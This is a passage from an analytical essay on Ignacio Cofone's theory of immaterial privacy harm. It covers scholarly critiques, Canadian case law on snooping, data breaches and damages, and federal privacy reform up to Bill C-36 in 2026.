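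Cofone would base privacy law on tort, which deals with harm to others, instead of on ideas from contract law. Companies would be strictly liable for consequential harms, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Cofone proposes this because companies control how likely and how serious these harms are. People could also sue for privacy harm without showing any further damage, and a company couldn't use its terms of service to avoid liability. Regulators would ban the riskiest practices and impose fines alongside these lawsuits.

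One objection is that liability would override people's own choices. Guggenberger (2024) makes this point most directly in *Privacy Beyond Consent*, one of nine commentaries in a symposium on the book published by the law blog Balkinization (2024). Cofone argued that we don't let car buyers accept the risk of an exploding engine. Guggenberger replies that people express their identity by sharing intimate photos or facts about their sexuality, which they don't do by losing an arm. A court can't tell whether sharing such things was harmful without asking what the person wanted, so it would still have to consider consent.

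Guggenberger also thinks real consent is possible. Anaesthetists explain the risks to each patient before surgery, and a law could require platforms to do the same before showing personalised advertisements. Most platforms couldn't afford to, so the requirement would limit data use. Strict consent rules for biometric data in Illinois and Texas have already led companies to withdraw some products.

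In his February 2025 reply, Cofone accepts that consent matters and says he objects to mass online agreements because they don't amount to meaningful consent. But he rejects the claim that courts would need to examine individual preferences, and says a well-designed system would use an objective standard. This answers only part of the objection, because a court applying an objective standard could disregard how someone feels about a photo but would still have to consider whether they posted it themselves. Cofone's comparison with battery supports this, since consent is generally a defence to battery and makes surgery lawful.

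Lawsuits also come too late for some harms. Zeide describes algorithms that filter which jobs, loans or courses people see. Someone who never sees a job advertisement doesn't know they have lost anything, so they won't sue. Bietti (2024), in *Can Private Law Protect Privacy in Today's Economy?*, also doubts that private lawsuits are enough, and Cofone agrees that high-risk systems need rules and audits before anyone uses them.

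### Where judges would draw the line

Cofone responds to the charge that his test is vague by arguing that judges already decide what is "reasonable" or "highly offensive". Zeide thinks his test would be harder to apply than those standards, because judges would have to choose between values that reasonable people dispute. For example, schools monitor students' messages to prevent suicide and violence, but the monitoring may also stop students from reading and writing freely. Because schools aren't seeking profit, a judge would also get little guidance from the term "exploitation".

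Cofone (2025), in *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 2*, largely accepts the point about judges. He writes that liability gives courts some power over contested values, and that this could have significant drawbacks in some political settings. On workplace surveillance, he says that any monitoring causes a loss of privacy and that exploitative monitoring causes harm. The judge still has to work out which monitoring is exploitative, which was the original question.

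Kaminski (2024), who supports more liability, argues in *Data Protection* that the choice of institution matters as much as the wording of the law. The EU's top court has given strong effect to rather procedural data protection rules because it can draw on a human rights charter. An American court applying Cofone's test would have no equivalent charter and might reach very different results.

Aggarwal (2024), in *Autonomy v. Autonomy in the Information Economy*, worries instead that courts might find too much harm. Some 49 million Americans have missing or thin credit files. A lender that draws inferences about them from other data could offer some of them cheaper loans, which might add more to their autonomy than the inference takes away. Aggarwal would regulate harmful uses of data but not the inferences themselves.

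Cofone replies that treating all data processing as harmful would be bad law, and his distinction between loss and harm allows for useful inferences. But the lender may not know in advance whom the data will help. If the same model lowers the interest rate for one applicant and raises it for another, a court must decide whether the lender exploited both of them, only the second, or neither.

### Setting damages

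Pasquale asks how courts would put a price on privacy harm. His example is the insurer Aetna, which mailed letters in envelopes whose clear windows revealed that the recipients took HIV drugs. Aetna settled for $17 million, or about $1,400 for each of roughly 12,000 people. Everyone affected would get at least $500, and those who suffered further financial or emotional distress could claim up to $20,000. Pasquale finds this sensible for people who noticed no effect, but far too little for someone whose family disowned them. If one recipient in a thousand suffered catastrophic harm valued at $1 million, the harm to those twelve people alone would total $12 million.

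In reply, Cofone suggests two existing models. Courts could award the damages they already give for injuries to dignity, which suits continental Europe, or those they give for the distress a reasonable person would have felt, which suits common law countries. Neither would require evidence of the plaintiff's actual feelings. He notes that the European Court of Human Rights has awarded an average of €16,000 per person in about two-thirds of the cases where it found a state had violated someone's privacy, and that some common law courts have awarded as much as $100,000 for emotional distress.

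These figures come from individual cases, but data practices affect thousands or millions of people at once. At €16,000 each, the Aetna recipients would have received about €190 million in total, more than ten times the settlement. Citron and Solove warn in their draft that when a company holds data on tens of millions of people, even small awards could bankrupt it without giving each person much. Cofone's proposed caps on damages would help, but a low cap might make exploitation affordable for the most profitable companies.

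European courts already face a version of this problem under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which gives people compensation for "non-material" damage. Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026) reports that in November 2025 Germany's highest civil court again held that merely losing control of personal data is enough. The case concerned users of a music streaming service whose data had appeared on the darknet.

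A Transformative Private Law article based on a December 2025 keynote argues for a narrower rule that would compensate people when someone uses their data as a mere means to private gain, financial or otherwise. Almost every breach of the GDPR involves some loss of control, so compensating every such loss would erase the distinction between breaking the law and causing damage, which the EU's top court requires national courts to keep. The narrower rule would also let large groups sue together on evidence of what the company did, without proof of each person's distress.

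## Immaterial privacy harm in Canadian law and scholarship

Canadian courts sometimes award damages for immaterial harm, so a plaintiff doesn't always need to show a financial loss. Who invaded the plaintiff's privacy, and whether they did it on purpose, often matters more. Someone who snoops through another person's records can owe damages even if nothing else happens. A company that fails to stop a hacker from stealing those records often owes nothing unless the theft causes further damage.

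### Snooping

The leading case is *Jones v. Tsige*, which the Ontario Court of Appeal decided in 2012. Sandra Jones and Winnie Tsige worked at different branches of the Bank of Montreal and didn't know each other, but Tsige was in a relationship with Jones's former husband. Over four years, Tsige looked at Jones's bank records at least 174 times. She said she wanted to find out whether the former husband was paying child support. She didn't pass the information on, and Jones lost no money.

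A lower court dismissed the claim because Ontario had no general tort of invasion of privacy. The Court of Appeal then recognised intrusion upon seclusion, borrowing it from American law. The defendant must have intentionally or recklessly invaded the plaintiff's private affairs without lawful justification, and a reasonable person must regard the invasion as highly offensive, causing distress, humiliation or anguish. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove economic loss. The court capped damages at C$20,000 in cases without economic loss and awarded Jones C$10,000.

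This comes close to compensating a bare privacy loss, since Tsige learned about Jones's finances and apparently did nothing with the information. But the court limited the tort to deliberate and significant invasions and excluded claims from people unusually concerned about their privacy. A strong intrinsic preference for privacy therefore doesn't help a plaintiff whose complaint would seem trivial to others. Cofone's later test is also objective, but it fits Jones's case awkwardly because it requires private gain, and Tsige stood to gain only an advantage in a family dispute about money.

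### Hacked databases

In *Owsianik v. Equifax* (2022), the same court considered the 2017 hack of the credit agency Equifax, which exposed the data of about 19,000 Canadians. The plaintiffs argued that Equifax had itself committed intrusion upon seclusion by being reckless about security. The court rejected this because the hackers had committed the intrusion. Equifax might still be liable for negligence or breach of contract, but people couldn't use those claims to get damages for immaterial harm merely because someone had invaded their privacy.

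After *Owsianik*, a bare privacy loss in Ontario can still support a claim for intrusion upon seclusion against the hacker, but not against the company that held the data. In practice, most victims will never identify the hacker. The court accepted that its ruling limited what people could recover, but thought this didn't justify treating a failure to prevent an intrusion as an intrusion. I think this is a reasonable reading of *Jones*, where the defendant looked at the records herself. But it means that two people whose records a stranger has read can have very different prospects, depending on whether they can identify the stranger.

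In *Setoguchi v. Uber* (2023), the Alberta Court of Appeal refused to let a class action over a data breach proceed, because negligence requires actual harm and the risk of future harm wasn't enough. Hackers had taken the names, phone numbers and email addresses of Uber users and drivers in 2016, in a breach affecting 57 million people worldwide. Uber paid the hackers US$100,000 to delete the data. The proposed representative, Dione Setoguchi, had no evidence that anyone had suffered fraud or identity theft as a result. Under this approach, a plaintiff who had lost only privacy would recover nothing.

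British Columbia's Privacy Act makes it a tort to violate someone's privacy "wilfully and without a claim of right", even without proof of damage. *G.D. v. South Coast British Columbia Transportation Authority* (2024) arose after hackers accessed the personal information, including banking details, of employees at the public transport authority TransLink. A lower court had held that the employees couldn't sue TransLink under the Act because TransLink hadn't invaded their privacy. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that an organisation that wilfully or recklessly fails to protect people's data might itself violate their privacy.

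The decision only allowed the case to continue, so the court awarded no damages and didn't find that TransLink had been reckless. If the employees proved recklessness, though, they could recover for the loss of privacy alone. That would depart substantially from Ontario's approach, although part of the difference comes from the wording of British Columbia's statute.

### Ordinary inconvenience in Quebec

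Quebec has its own civil law and protects privacy in both its Civil Code and its human rights charter. In *Lamoureux* (2022), an inspector for IIROC, the body that then regulated Canadian investment dealers, had left an unencrypted laptop on a train. It contained information about roughly 50,000 investors. Danny Lamoureux sued on their behalf for stress and for the inconvenience of watching their accounts and dealing with credit agencies.

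IIROC admitted fault, but the Quebec Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of the claim because the investors' worries and extra chores didn't go beyond the ordinary inconveniences of life in society. The evidence also didn't connect the lost laptop to later cases of identity theft. The investors received no punitive damages either, since IIROC hadn't harmed them intentionally and had responded properly to the loss.

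Quebec law does compensate more serious immaterial harm. In *Aubry v. Éditions Vice-Versa* (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an award of C$2,000 to a woman whose photograph a magazine had published without her consent when she was 17. She testified that people had laughed at her. The court required separate proof of the violation of her rights and the resulting harm, which makes it difficult to claim for a loss of privacy alone.

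*Lamoureux* also exposes an uncertainty in Cofone's theory. Nobody may ever have read the files on the laptop. If nobody did, no observer became more certain about the investors, so they suffered no privacy loss in Cofone's sense, even though they had lost control of their information and had reason to worry. It would also be hard to say that IIROC had exploited them, since it was a non-profit regulator that gained nothing by losing the laptop.

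### What Canadian scholars have taken from Cofone

*Jones* predates Cofone's article by seven years, and the later decisions rest on existing tort, contract and civil law. The article appeared in a leading Canadian law journal, but it has had little visible influence on Canadian scholarship either. Canadian discussion of Cofone's work focuses on his 2023 book, *The Privacy Fallacy*, and addresses the liability proposal more than the argument about people with nothing to hide.

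The main example is a 2026 special issue of the Quebec law journal *Lex Electronica*, *About (and Around) Ignacio Cofone's The Privacy Fallacy*. It grew out of a March 2025 workshop on the book and contains five commentaries, on subjects including health law and the idea of privacy as control over information.

In *Recognizing Privacy Harm*, Zeide (2026) returns to three challenges she raised in the Balkinization symposium: surveillance meant to protect people, conflicts between privacy values, and algorithms that exclude people without their knowledge. Her examples of protective surveillance include health care as well as schools. Suppose a hospital scans patients' messages for signs of suicidal thoughts. One patient gets help in time, while another stops confiding in a nurse. A judge would have to weigh the two patients' interests against each other and would need to know how well the scanning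 works.

The Canadian cases mostly involve people who found out what had happened. Jones learned what Tsige was doing, and companies usually tell customers about a hack. Making immaterial harm easier to claim wouldn't help people who don't know that an algorithm has excluded them.

Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, examines Canadian case law most directly. In *Intrusion upon Seclusion, Gender, and the Privacy Fallacy*, Scassa (2026) discusses a class action over unauthorised access to women's hospital records. Her description matches *Broutzas v. Rouge Valley Health System*, an Ontario case in which hospital employees passed new mothers' contact details to people selling education savings plans. The courts played down the intrusion partly because women commonly tell others about a birth. Scassa argues that this reasoning reflects gendered assumptions about which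 information deserves protection, and that the "highly offensive" threshold is too narrow.

Her criticism is persuasive on this point. A woman who announces a birth to her friends hasn't agreed to let a hospital employee sell her phone number. Cofone and Robertson's measure of privacy would distinguish between the two disclosures, because the salesperson learns something new even if her friends already know it. This leaves open how much the women should receive and whether a sales call is as serious as someone reading a medical history, but the courts could have considered those questions when setting damages, without treating the information as barely private.

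Penney (2026), in *Privacy Fallacies and Fatalism*, traces the common belief that privacy is dead back to early photography and gives four causes: new technologies with unfamiliar risks, the impossibility of managing one's own privacy, real or perceived public apathy, and scepticism about intangible harm. Recognising such harm in law would therefore help to counter the fatalism. If Penney is right, people may also value privacy more than their behaviour suggests, since someone who thinks privacy is already lost has little reason to pay for it.

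### Cofone's proposals to the Privacy Commissioner

Cofone addressed Canadian policy more directly in a report commissioned by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, the federal privacy regulator. The report covers how to adapt the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the main federal privacy law for businesses, to AI.

PIPEDA allows some compensation for immaterial harm. A person who has complained to the Commissioner can go to the Federal Court, which may award damages for humiliation. In 2010 the court awarded C$5,000 to a man after TransUnion gave a bank wrong information about his credit and the bank refused him a loan. But in another case that year, it awarded nothing to a man whose gym had told his employer how often he went. The judge said damages were for the most egregious situations, so a loss of privacy alone is unlikely to qualify.

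Cofone's *Policy Proposals for PIPEDA Reform to Address Artificial Intelligence Report* (2020) recommended letting people sue over breaches of the Act without waiting for the Commissioner to investigate. It suggested a possible range of C$100 to C$10,000 in damages for each breach. To limit the cost to businesses, the law could give them 30 days to correct a problem before anyone sued, or make plaintiffs pay the legal fees for frivolous claims. Cofone acknowledged that the cap on damages would often make individual lawsuits not worth the expense, but thought the right to sue could be useful in class actions over widespread breaches.

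A fixed range would avoid much of the argument over how to price immaterial harm, but it could become very expensive. If each of the 50,000 investors in *Lamoureux* had a claim for one breach, the total would be C$5 million at the bottom of the range and C$500 million at the top.

Another recommendation dealt with harm explicitly. It would let companies choose among precautions such as privacy impact assessments and outside audits. If a company failed to take measures and "material or non-material harm" followed, people could sue. This is more cautious than the book's proposal of strict liability for consequential harm, because a company that had taken proper precautions would have a defence. The suggested wording doesn't define non-material harm, so a court could limit it to distress or include the privacy loss itself.

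Some of the other recommendations would bring more privacy losses under the law. Cofone wanted PIPEDA to cover inferences about people as well as the information companies collect from them, and to let people correct wrong inferences. Cofone also wanted the Act to apply to de-identified data, because it can reveal facts about a group and lead to discrimination against its members even if nobody identifies them. A later white paper, *Privacy Act Reform for the Age of AI* (Cofone, 2026), makes the related criticism that the federal Privacy Act, which applies to government institutions, concentrates on what they collect.

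The Commissioner's office drew on the 2020 report for its own recommendations, *A Regulatory Framework for AI*. The Library of Parliament later listed the Commissioner's AI proposals among the calls for reform that preceded Bill C-27, a 2022 attempt to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules. This listing shows that the proposals reached the people working on reform, but not that Parliament adopted Cofone's view of harm.

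### Federal reform in 2026

The government is on its third attempt at privacy law reform, as Karadeglija (2026) noted in *Ottawa to introduce privacy, clean drinking water legislation this week*. Bills from 2020 and 2022 failed to become law. On 15 June 2026 it introduced Bill C-36, which would enact a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act and, according to CP24's *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion* (2026), recognise privacy as a fundamental right. The bill was still before Parliament in September, when Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, expected the autumn session to decide whether it would pass.

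The penalties have received most of the attention. Rijo reports a maximum of C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, while Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) reports C$25 million or 5%. They are probably describing different penalties, since the 2022 bill had the same two maximums, the lower for administrative penalties and the higher for offences. Fines punish companies and may deter them, but they don't compensate the people whose privacy the companies invaded.

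For that, people would need the bill's separate right to sue for damages over contraventions. The earlier bills had a similar right, with two restrictions that Cofone's 2020 proposals would have avoided. According to the law firm Dentons, a person had to have suffered "loss or injury" and generally had to wait for the regulator to find a contravention. During the committee's work on Bill C-27, the government official Runa Angus said the right was for "somebody who has lost something because of a privacy violation" (openparliament.ca).

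That description seems to require consequential harm, but the word "injury" could include humiliation or serious distress. If the new right follows the same model, people could probably sue for some immaterial harm, but it would remain doubtful whether they could sue for a privacy loss alone. A judge who followed *Lamoureux* might also dismiss ordinary worry as too minor. The change of wording matters because, according to the text published by the Parliament of Canada, Bill C-36 would replace the first 30 sections of PIPEDA, including the one that expressly allows damages for humiliation.

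Nobody can use the new right yet. Law professor Michael Geist estimates that the law wouldn't take effect until about 2030, according to Parliament Audit. Until a new law takes effect, people with a federal claim must still complain under PIPEDA first, and their chances of suing over harm that caused no financial loss will otherwise depend largely on their province.
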